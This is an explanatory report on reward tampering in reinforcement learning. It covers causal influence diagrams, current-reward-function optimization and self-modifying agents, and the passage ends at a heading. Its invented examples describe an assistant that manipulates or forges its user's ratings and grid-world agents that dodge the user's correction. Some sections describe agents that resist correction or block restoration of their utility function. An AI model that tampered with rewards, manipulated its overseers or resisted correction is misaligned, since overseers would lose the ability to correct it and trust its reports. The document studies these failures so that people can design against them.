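# Formal designs that tie an AI's objective to an unaltered human

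## The problem of an objective that depends on a person the agent can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Designers often cannot write down what they want as a formula, so they have a person approve or disapprove of the system's actions, and the system learns to do more of whatever earned approval. But the person, the messages she sends and the computer that turns them into a score are all part of the world in which the system acts. A system that can change any of these can raise its score without doing what she asked for. Over the past two decades, researchers have proposed several formal designs that aim to keep the system from gaining by such interference, most of them by tying its objective to the person as she is, or would have been, without the interference.

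### Agents, states and rewards

An *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program that steers a car or one that answers mail. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, in as much detail as the problem requires. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and the furniture may be enough. For an agent acting in the wider world, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the state may have to cover the entire universe as physics describes it. That state would include the brain of the person who gives the approval.

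The usual mathematical model of an agent is the Markov decision process, which runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the world is in state $S_t$ and the agent takes an *action* $A_t$. The next state $S_{t+1}$ comes from a probability distribution that depends only on $S_t$ and $A_t$. Each state gives the agent a number $R_t$, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action given what the agent knows, and the agent looks for the policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards.

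Agents rarely have access to the whole state. They have *observations*, such as camera images, text, or satellite receiver readings, which are only partial evidence of the state. A camera image of a full shelf could come from a full shelf or from a photograph of one taped over the lens.

### Two reward functions and two ways to tamper

The *intended reward function* is the scoring rule that expresses what the human wants done. The *implemented reward function* is the rule that actually produces the agent's reward, typically a program running on a nearby computer. Everitt and colleagues give the intended rule a fixed parameter $\Theta_*$ and the implemented one a parameter $\Theta_t$ that can differ from step to step. The agent receives $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, while the user cares about $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The problem arises because $\Theta_t$ can vary, so the agent may be able to change it.

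The two rules can also differ because of bad drafting. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes *gaming* a reward function, where the agent exploits a loophole in a rule without changing it, from *tampering*, where it changes the rule. Some versions of the video game Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that used the bug to redefine the score would be tampering. The formal designs described here deal with tampering, and none of them corrects a badly drafted rule.

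The definition of *reward function tampering* depends on what the designers expect. They assume that certain conditions will hold (the agent does not rewrite the program that computes its reward or manipulate the feedback used to train that program) and that the implemented reward function will then match the intended one, immediately or eventually. An agent tampers when it influences the implemented reward function by making one of these conditions fail. For example, a household device that receives wireless software updates from its manufacturer could work out how to write its own update that sets its reward to the maximum whatever it does.

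An agent can tamper without touching any code. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which the user wants diamonds but the implemented rule at first rewards rocks. The user corrects the rule if the agent passes her. An agent that detours around her to keep being rewarded for rocks has broken a condition that the designers were relying on. The designers also decide which squares represent "the reward function" and "the user", since the mathematics of the grid doesn't specify this. Without that interpretation, the question of whether the agent has tampered has no answer.

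In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the scoring rule alone but falsifies the information the rule receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car might earn reward when its satellite receiver shows that it has arrived. If the car finds a bug that makes the receiver show it at the destination, it can stop driving and still earn the reward. Inputs can vary harmlessly, as a camera's view does when the camera turns, so a change counts as tampering only when the relation between the world and the input leaves the range the designers intended. In the extreme case, called a delusion box in the literature, the agent controls everything its reward function receives.

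The distinction matters in practice because a scoring program's input is a string of bits, so engineers can test the program on any input they like. They cannot do this with a camera, whose input is a state of the world. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when either kind of tampering can benefit the agent. The arrows in these graphs show what can affect what and what the agent knows when it acts.

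### When a person does the scoring

Standard reinforcement learning theory excludes this problem by assuming that the agent always observes the true reward. In *REALab*, a paper on a simulation platform for studying tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that this assumption will usually be false where humans give the feedback. Their main example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets her dependent on addictive games, her preferences may become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. Her ratings may then rise, although she might not have endorsed the change beforehand.

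Everitt and colleagues do not expect defences such as encrypting the scoring process or isolating the computer it runs on to keep working as agents become more capable, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. Such defences are weaker still when the score depends on a person. Kumar and colleagues note that tampering is easier to avoid when the task concerns inanimate objects than when it requires talking to the supervisor, and an assistant that may not talk to its user is of little use. Researchers are therefore interested in designs under which an agent that could influence the person would gain nothing by doing so.

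### Alice and her assistant

This example is invented for illustration, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. Alice rates her AI assistant at the end of each day, and the rating is the assistant's reward. Today the assistant can either *work* or *persuade*. If it works, it deals with her correspondence, which is worth 6 by the standards she holds this morning. If it persuades, it spends the day talking her into lower standards and gets little else done, which is worth only 2 by this morning's standards. But her lowered standards add 8 points to the rating she gives. Observed approval is therefore 6 for working and 2 + 8 = 10 for persuading. An assistant that maximizes observed approval will persuade, so it gets a higher rating even though it served Alice worse by the standards she held that morning.

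The sum has the form that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use to study the problem. They write observed approval as true approval plus an offset, where the offset depends on the state the agent has brought about:

$$\text{observed approval} = \delta(s,a) + c_{s'}$$

Here $\delta(s,a)$ is the person's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$, and the offset $c_{s'}$ is the distortion in the next state $s'$. They treat the additive form as a simplification, too strict for many real settings, but it gives an exact condition for when tampering scores higher than the action the person would truly like best. Let $D$ be the amount by which tampering raises the probability of reaching the distorted state, compared with that action. Tampering scores higher whenever the offset exceeds the loss in true approval divided by $D$.

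In Alice's case the loss is 6 − 2 = 4 and the offset is 8, so persuasion gives a higher expected rating when its chance of success is above one half. At 60 percent, for example, the expected rating is 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8, compared with a certain 6 without persuasion. If the offset were 80, any chance above 5 percent would be enough.

In one variant of this example, with the same numbers, the assistant leaves Alice's standards alone. It spends the day getting into her email account and sends itself a rating of 10 in her name, though she would give it a 2 if asked.

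In another variant, the assistant changes Alice's mind without deceiving her. Alice has always insisted on paper copies of her invoices, but the assistant spends the day scanning them instead. By the standards she held that morning, this work is worth 2. The assistant then points out, correctly, that her tax office accepts scans. Alice checks, agrees that the paper was a waste of time, and gives the day a 10.

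| What the assistant does | Worth by Alice's original standards | Added to the report | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Persuades her to lower her standards | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Forges a message from her account | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Changes her mind by an honest argument | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The last three rows use the same arithmetic, but most people would judge them very differently. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with Bob, a user whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he would want the system never to show him conspiracy material, but afterwards he would want it always to do so. They observe that the same mathematical structure also fits a story in which the influence looks welcome. They conclude that the right objective may sometimes be impossible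 to identify from the formal structure alone.

Kumar and colleagues define the true reward for their personal assistant as the user's satisfaction according to her "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", and corruption as the gap between those preferences and the ones she reports. This definition resolves the forgery case and, on any ordinary view of persuasion, the persuasion case. How it applies to the scanned invoices depends on what counts as "manipulation".

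The distinction between input tampering and reward function tampering does not by itself settle how to classify a case. Forging a message from Alice is input tampering if the reward function is the program that receives her messages, but it is reward function tampering if the reward function is Alice and the message is her output. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing whatever computes the feedback is equivalent to changing its output if the agent observes the same feedback, so the label does not affect the assistant's score, though it may affect the choice of remedy.

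### What a pointer to a person takes for granted

Despite this trouble, designers make an AI's objective depend on a person mostly because the alternative, specifying her values directly, looks worse. Leike, Krueger and colleagues write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user has only an implicit understanding of the task. Alice could not write out what she values, in what proportions and with what exceptions, and nobody else could do it for her. Deferring to her seems to avoid the job. The designers specify "whatever Alice wants", so they need only a pointer to her and no description of her values. The pointer covers her wishes even if they are complicated or she has never put them into words. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* takes nearly the opposite view, that the conceptually difficult part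 is the pointing rather than the values.

We can ask three questions about every design to find out what such a pointer assumes. The names for the answers are this report's own.

A design's *locating assumption* identifies which thing in the world, or in the agent's model of the world, is the human. The forged message can exploit a mistake in this assumption even when the other two assumptions hold. Suppose the designers fix this morning's standards as the ones that count, and the program turns Alice's words into numbers without error. If the program also takes "Alice" to be whoever writes from Alice's account, the assistant can still write "10" from that account and collect the reward. A learning system can make this kind of mistake without anyone having chosen it. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski imagines teaching a system what bridge-building is from examples that humans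 have labelled. The hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "what humans labelled as building a bridge" will always fit those examples at least as well as the intended one. More examples of the same kind cannot refute it, because nobody can label an example both positive and negative. Something similar could happen to a concept of Alice learned from her past ratings, since "the source of these messages" fits them perfectly.

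The *baseline assumption* concerns which state of the human counts as unaltered. In the persuasion case, the assistant has the right person, and her 10 is a sincere and accurate report of what she now thinks. But the score comes from Alice in the evening, after a day of the assistant's talk, when it should have come from Alice in the morning. Using her morning state does not always help, though, because it would have the assistant printing invoices forever. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who, for her health, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are hers, and it is not obvious which the assistant should follow.

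The remaining assumption, the *reading assumption*, concerns how the human's states or behaviour become a score. Even if the assistant has correctly identified Alice and has done nothing to change her, it may see her order takeaway four evenings a week and infer that she values takeaway, when in fact she is tired and would rather have cooked. In an example from Wentworth, an AI shows a person pictures from various possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, which she mostly misses because the pictures hardly show it. She gives a low rank to the few where mass graves appear in news footage, so the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. More careful questions would help with that, but they would not help a system that goes only by her choices, because choices depend on what a person believes and on what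 she can affect. Alice may care about the happiness of people she can never affect, and no record of her choices would show it.

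## How causal influence diagrams show when tampering can pay

Alice's assistant gains by persuading her when the rise in her rating outweighs the value of the neglected work. Designers rarely have the numbers for that comparison before they build a system. They are more likely to know what can affect what, for instance that the assistant can write to Alice, that her standards affect her ratings and that her ratings set its reward. A causal influence diagram records this knowledge, and a designer can use it to work out which things an agent could gain by controlling.

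### The diagram

Analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system will do if it maximizes a given objective.

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never form a loop. A *decision node*, usually drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A *utility node*, usually a diamond, is a number, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers. No arrows leave a utility node. Every other node is a *chance node*, usually a circle. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable can causally influence the other. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. The agent's policy can depend only on variables with these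 links.

The graph contains no quantities. To calculate a rating, someone must also supply a function for each chance and utility node that calculates the node's value from the nodes pointing to it and some random noise. The agent then supplies its policy as the function for the decision node. Many sets of functions fit the same graph.

Researchers have applied these diagrams to problems beyond reward tampering. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work on honesty, deception and manipulation, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalize the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

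### A test for incentives

Alice's example can be drawn with three nodes: what the assistant does today ($D$), Alice's standards this evening ($J$) and her rating ($R$), which is the utility node. The arrows are $D \to J$, $J \to R$ and $D \to R$, the last because the rating also reflects how much work got done.

To find out whether the assistant gains by controlling $J$, it is not enough to ask what would have happened if it had worked instead of persuading. That would change Alice's standards and the amount of work together. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore change one node and hold the agent's real decision fixed. Call the node $X$, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of the utility nodes. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what that sum would be if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the agent's real decision acted on everything else as before. The agent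 has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if this swap changes the total it can expect, whichever optimal policy it follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\,]$$

Both expectations take into account what the agent observes before it decides.

With the numbers used earlier, the assistant's best decision is to persuade, which earns a 10. If it spent the day persuading but Alice ended up with the standards she would have had after a day of ordinary work, she would rate the day 2. Because the ratings differ, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her standards.

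The theorem in *Agent Incentives* lets us check for this without any numbers. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions that fits the graph produces the incentive. Alice's graph has the path $D \to J \to R$, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on $J$.

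To prove one direction, suppose no such path exists. Then either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect utility. In the first case, $X$ has the same value under $d$ as under the real decision, so the swap changes nothing. In the second, the swap may change $X$ but not utility. The other direction requires an example, for every graph with such a path, in which the incentive exists. For the chain $D \to X \to U$, let $D$ be 0 or 1, let $X$ copy $D$ and let $U$ copy $X$. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, and replacing $X$ with the value it would have had under decision 0 cuts the utility to 0.

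The test ignores side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the fire. The car doesn't affect his payment, so he has no incentive to control it, but he destroys it anyway. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to change Alice may still change her a great deal while pursuing something else.

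The theorem covers a single decision, whereas reinforcement learning involves many. Everitt, Carey and colleagues handle this by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Another method fixes the policies for later steps and analyses one action at a time. *MONA* (2025) applies the theorem this way to Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method in which an action earns credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state and reward, which include the overseer's approval. If an assistant could change Alice's mind before she rated the action, this test would therefore not rule out an incentive to do so.

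### Adding a reward function that can change

In the diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, each state $S_t$ has an arrow to its reward $R_t$, and the state and the action $A_t$ both have arrows to the next state $S_{t+1}$. The first action can therefore affect reward only by changing the world, along paths such as $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. This is what the designers intend, but the scoring rule doesn't appear in the graph, which amounts to assuming that nothing can alter it.

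Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption in their paper on reward tampering. They add a node $\Theta_t$ for the implemented reward function at each step, with an arrow to $R_t$, and a node $\Theta_*$ for the intended one. The implemented function at the next step comes from the distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$$

so $\Theta_{t+1}$ has arrows from the present rule, the intended rule, the state and the action. These arrows cover the user's corrections as well as anything the agent can do to the rule.

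The graph now contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent can raise its observed reward $R(S_2;\Theta_2)$ by changing either the state $S_2$ or the rule $\Theta_2$, but it can raise the intended reward $R(S_2;\Theta_*)$ only through the state, because no arrow leads into $\Theta_*$. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 1 that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. An *instrumental goal* is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its objective. They note an exception when the rule already gives every state the maximum reward, since the agent then has nothing to gain by tampering.

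Input tampering has a matching path. The reward function receives an observation $O_t$ instead of the state $S_t$, and a new node $\Theta^O_t$ represents how the observation depends on the state, so that $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$. For example, $\Theta^O_t$ might represent a clear lens in normal use and a lens with a photograph taped over it after tampering. If the agent can affect $\Theta^O_t$, the path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs of its reward function.

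When the agent and the scoring rule share a camera, the agent also has a reason not to blind itself, because it needs the picture to choose its next action, along the path $O_2 \to A_2 \to R_3$. A path that reaches reward only through the agent's own later choices gives it a reason to make the observation more informative and no reason to falsify it. That restraint disappears if the scoring rule has its own input. For example, when Alice's assistant forges her rating, only the rating program receives the forgery, so the assistant can still read her correspondence perfectly well.

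### Rocks and diamonds

The grid world with the rocks and diamonds contains these paths in their simplest form. The agent can push some of the objects into a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, make up the implemented reward function:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each number has its own *reward-parameter tile* on the grid and flips sign when the agent steps on that tile. The user is also a tile, and visiting this *user tile* sets both numbers to their intended values. The agent can walk over all three tiles, but the designers assume that it will not avoid the user tile or step on the parameter tiles.

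An optimal standard agent breaks these assumptions. It sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 1 + 1 = 2 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

In a second version, the agent can tamper with the scoring rule's input. The agent and the rule share a view of only four squares, and reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the most recent view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. These fakes stay in the view as the agent moves, and adding a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

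### What a path proves

The theorem's proof holds for every set of functions that fits the graph, so if no path runs through Alice's standards, the assistant cannot have an incentive to control them. A path through her standards shows only that some set of functions would produce the incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strengths of different incentives.

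Alice's three-node graph shows how much this leaves undetermined. The graph can stay the same while only the number of points that lowered standards add to a rating changes.

| Points added by lowered standards | Rating for working | Rating for persuading | Best decision | Control incentive on her standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Work | No |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Work | Yes |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | Persuade | Yes |

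In the middle row, the assistant works honestly but still has a control incentive, because a day of work would have earned 9 if Alice's standards had also dropped. An agent can therefore have the formal incentive even if it won't tamper.

Under Ward and colleagues' stricter definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would do just as well with another action that was guaranteed to cause that outcome. When lowered standards add 8 points, the assistant intends to lower them. If working were also guaranteed to lower them, it would earn 14 points, and the assistant would have no reason to persuade. When lowered standards add 3 points, the assistant chooses to work and has no such intention. This definition is closer to what people mean when they worry about manipulation. But Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is identical to the one for a control incentive,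 so no test that uses the graph alone can separate the middle row from the bottom one.

The guarantee from a missing path applies to optimal policies, and a trained system may not follow one. It also depends on every arrow missing from the diagram being absent in the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the rule that a directed path should connect two nodes exactly when an outside change to one could affect the other, so leaving out an arrow is a factual claim. In an example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a recommender system is rewarded for clicks and so may gain by changing its users' opinions. They remove that path by instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its predictions already include the effect of earlier posts on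 the user's opinions, the diagram is wrong to omit the arrow.

### What the designer has to supply

Even a correct graph does not show which influences count as tampering. In the grid world, the agent can affect the future rule through its own position, along $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$. It uses this path both when it detours around the user to avoid being corrected and when it walks up to the user and accepts the correction. Only the designers' conditions distinguish the two cases. Everitt and colleagues call these *intended-RF conditions* and represent them as a set of combinations of state and action.

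The graph depends on which squares the designers count as the reward function. If a modeller left the two parameter tiles inside the state, the diagram would be that of an ordinary Markov decision process. Gathering diamonds and flipping a parameter would both affect reward along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, with no separate path for tampering. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* describes the process with a modifiable reward function as an ordinary Markov decision process whose state has been split into two nodes. Both diagrams can be accurate, and the modeller chooses between more detail and a clearer overall picture.

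The choice matters more when a person provides the score. Suppose a designer draws Alice as a single node $H$. The assistant's decision $D$ affects the day's work $W$, the work affects Alice, and Alice determines the reward $R$. The assistant can also affect her directly, so there is an arrow $D \to H$. By the test, the assistant has a control incentive on Alice, but so would any assistant whose reward depends on pleasing her. Cutting every path through $H$ would remove both the incentive to manipulate her and the incentive to do her correspondence.

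Now the designer replaces $H$ with two nodes, her judgement $J$ and the message $M$ that arrives from her account. The reward depends on the message, which normally depends on the work and her judgement.

| What the assistant does | Path with Alice as one node | Path with judgement and message separate |
|---|---|---|
| Works | $D \to W \to H \to R$ | $D \to W \to M \to R$ |
| Persuades her to lower her standards | $D \to H \to R$ | $D \to J \to M \to R$ |
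| Forges a message from her account | $D \to H \to R$ | $D \to M \to R$ |
| Changes her mind by an honest argument | $D \to H \to R$ | $D \to J \to M \to R$ |

With two nodes, forgery has its own path. This matters most when the designers think they have dealt with the problem. Suppose they forbid the assistant to talk to Alice, and this does stop it from influencing her. With one node, they would delete the arrow $D \to H$, leaving honest work as the only path to reward. With two nodes, they would delete $D \to J$, and the theorem would correctly rule out any incentive to control her judgement. But $D \to M$ would remain, because the assistant can still get into her account. The single node hid this path because the designers took the node to represent Alice, while the program was reading her mailbox. The locating assumption entered the analysis when someone labelled that node.

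The more detailed diagram still puts persuasion and honest argument on the same path. To separate them, the designer could split $J$ into what Alice knows about her tax office and how demanding she is. That might work for the scanned invoices, but the designer would need to know beforehand which changes in Alice are improvements and which are damage, and the diagram was supposed to help with that kind of problem.

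The agent may also divide the world differently from its designers. Everitt and colleagues mostly use one diagram for both reality and the agent's beliefs, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most of what matters. Ward and colleagues give an example in which the agent's beliefs differ from reality. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The uncle and the pedestrian are the same man, but Louis's model has a separate node for each, and his intentions depend on his model. An assistant's model could likewise have one node for Alice and another for the source of her ratings. The designers' diagram would then be a poor guide to what the assistant will try to control.

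### Can anyone check the drawing?

Everitt, Carey and colleagues accept that someone must already know the causal relations, and add that many follow from how the designers built the system. This is reasonable for the arrow from a rating to a reward, but nobody designed the arrow from an assistant's conversation to Alice's standards. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, calls this form of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph. Its own approach is to install an incentive in a running system and measure whether behaviour changes.

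Data can test some of the arrows. As *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, researchers can check whether a proposed graph is compatible with the data, or work backwards from the data to the graphs that could have produced them. But a graph with every possible arrow is compatible with almost any data, so these methods usually add a preference for simpler graphs. For tampering, this preference errs in the dangerous direction, because it removes arrows that the data do not require, and a proof that an agent has no incentive to tamper depends on those arrows being absent. If the assistant has never been inside Alice's account, its logs will contain no evidence of an arrow from $D$ to $M$. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. For example, testers could give the assistant her password and record what happens.

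The agent's own behaviour is another source of evidence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents whose utility is known. Suppose an agent responds almost optimally to every local change that experimenters make to its environment, including changes that hide information from it. For almost all diagrams that meet some regularity conditions, its responses determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. If the responses are perfectly optimal, they determine the graph exactly. In principle, experimenters could use these responses to find out whether a tampering path exists, but they would have to include the changes that make tampering possible.

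Without such changes, an AI's past behaviour can be too little evidence to predict what it will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects perfectly in its training environment. They construct two causal models that both fit everything observed there, with the first treatment succeeding 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. The AI then moves to patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. The success rates become 20 and 80 percent under one model, and 80 and 40 percent under the other. The best treatment therefore depends on which model the AI has internalized, and observers cannot tell which one that is. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can sometimes rule out particular decisions, more easily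 when the new condition was already common in training. Similarly, if an assistant has only ever worked without access to Alice's mailbox, observers have little evidence of what it would do with access.

All these methods start from a list of variables someone has already chosen. If the list has a single entry for Alice's ratings, a sincere 10 and a forged 10 are recorded identically, and more data will not distinguish them.

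## Scoring the future with the present reward function

Alice's assistant can get a higher rating by persuading her to change the standards she will use to rate the day this evening. Designers could instead make the assistant judge each plan by predicting what the world will be like this evening and rating that outcome by the standards Alice holds this morning. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*.

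At step $k$, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of the first sum below, where $m$ is the last step. A current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of the second.

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in a subscript. The first scores each future step with the rule in force at that step, which the agent may have altered by then. The second scores every future step with $\Theta_k$, the rule already in place when the agent acts at step $k$. Nothing the agent does can change $\Theta_k$, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ disappears from the causal influence diagram.

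Suppose for now that Alice's standards are the reward function and that the assistant can apply them to any day it imagines. By this morning's standards, working scores 6. Persuading her scores 2, because the other 8 points came from the standards she would hold afterwards. Persuasion scores 2 whether it succeeds or fails, so the chance of success no longer matters. The assistant may correctly predict that a persuaded Alice would rate it higher, but it does not count that rating.

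### From the Gödel machine to observation-utility maximizers

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the *Gödel machine* (2007). This is a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its source code, including its reward function, if it first proves that the change will raise its expected utility. Schmidhuber had the machine evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. If it used the rewritten function, it could easily justify switching to one that always returns the maximum reward.

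In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, a goal that does not match human goals. He defines an *observation-utility maximizer* as an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski writes that a standard agent tries to predict the output of the part of itself that computes utility, while an observation-utility agent uses that part, as it is now, to assess its plans.

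Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published two papers on related agents in 2011. One, on self-modification, discussed a way of valuing the future that later work developed into a theorem. The other, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also considered environments that can read and write the agent's program. An agent in such an environment can lose its goals without choosing to.

### Which function, and which future self?

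When an agent that can change itself evaluates a plan, it must choose which utility function to score the future with and which policy to assume will select its later actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates these two choices. In its model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next policy or next utility function. The model deliberately overstates what a real system could do by letting the agent make any such change at any time.

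| Agent (2016 name) | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

In one example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Utilities in the model lie between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, so no future can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum is 10. A hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by typing the command. Afterwards it has no reason to play well and only needs to stop anyone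 from restoring the old function.

The realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it foresees that a successor with a constant utility function would play any move, and its current function assigns low value to lost games. The proof extends this reasoning to every later step. Suppose a successor would play badly in some position the agent might meet. The agent assigns every possible observation a positive probability, so the bad move lowers the expected value of installing that successor. An optimal agent will therefore keep its old policy or choose an equally good one, and its successor will do the same. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The stronger theorem here covers all optimal policies, however they break ties, but only in situations that the agent actually reaches.

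The ignorant agent also uses its current function, yet it can perform arbitrarily badly. It predicts the future as if its present policy will always choose its actions, so it rates two plans equally if they differ only in how they modify the agent. It may wreck its own circuitry without expecting any loss. Everitt, Filan and colleagues conclude that self-modification is safe only if the agent both uses its current function and foresees what the modification will do.

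In that conclusion, "safe" means good by the standards of the original function. The realistic agent is what its designers want if that function is right, but if they made a mistake in it and try to fix it, the agent will resist.

### Two ways to plan for a changed function

The agent plans with $\Theta_1$ at step 1 and with $\Theta_2$ at step 2. When the two differ, the agent may undo its own work. In the rocks and diamonds world, it could push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, once the user has corrected its reward function, clear them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and decision theorists call this behaviour *time-inconsistent*.

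A *change-considering* agent foresees this when it plans. It knows that its later selves will follow whatever reward function they have then, and it scores their predicted behaviour with the one it has now. This is the realistic agent under another name. Its interest in the future reward function runs along the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

where $\Theta_1$ computes $R_3$. The future function no longer affects the score directly, but it affects what the next self does, and the score depends on that. Everitt and colleagues state the consequence as their Claim 2: under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" has a precise meaning here. The agent wants every policy that is optimal under the next function to be optimal under the present one too, so it can accept a rewrite that leaves its choices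 as good as before.

A *change-ignoring* agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and keep using its present reward function. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already used this idea to design agents that do not resist interruption. In the diagram of the agent's objective, $\Theta_2$ has no path to any reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future reward function (Claim 3). This claim needs two of the three assumptions.

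An invented example shows how the plans differ. Suppose the assistant's scoring program mistakenly gives 6 points for an afternoon of printing invoices and 2 for scanning them. Alice intends to correct the program at noon, after which it will score scanning higher. The assistant can avoid the correction by staying offline over lunch, but doing so loses it 1 point.

| | Change-considering agent expects | Change-ignoring agent expects |
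|---|---|---|
| Dodge the correction | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Accept the correction | 2 | 6 |

The change-considering assistant knows that it will scan if corrected, and scanning is worth only 2 under the present program, so it stays offline. The change-ignoring assistant expects to print whether or not it stays offline, so it sees no reason to give up a point by doing so. It lets Alice correct the program and then spends the afternoon scanning. It was easy to correct because it wrongly predicted that it would still print.

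The grid world gives the same result. An optimal change-considering agent avoids the user and both parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. An optimal change-ignoring agent does not avoid the user or step on the parameter tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. These results were derived for optimal agents, without training any. They also depend partly on the layout, because the user stands on the square next to the agent's starting point, on the direct route to the rocks and diamonds. If she had stood in a far corner, a change-ignoring agent would have had no reason to seek her out.

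A change-ignoring agent plans the same way as the "ignorant" agent of 2016. The earlier paper treats its indifference as a defect because the agent might damage itself, while the later one treats it as an advantage because the user stays free to correct the agent. Both are right, since the figures in the table are the same whether Alice or an intruder comes to alter the program at noon. The change-considering assistant keeps either of them out, and the change-ignoring one lets either in. Everitt and colleagues therefore base the choice on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer may not be free to choose, since some common learning algorithms seem to favor one kind of planning even if nobody intended it.

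### Three assumptions that are easy to miss

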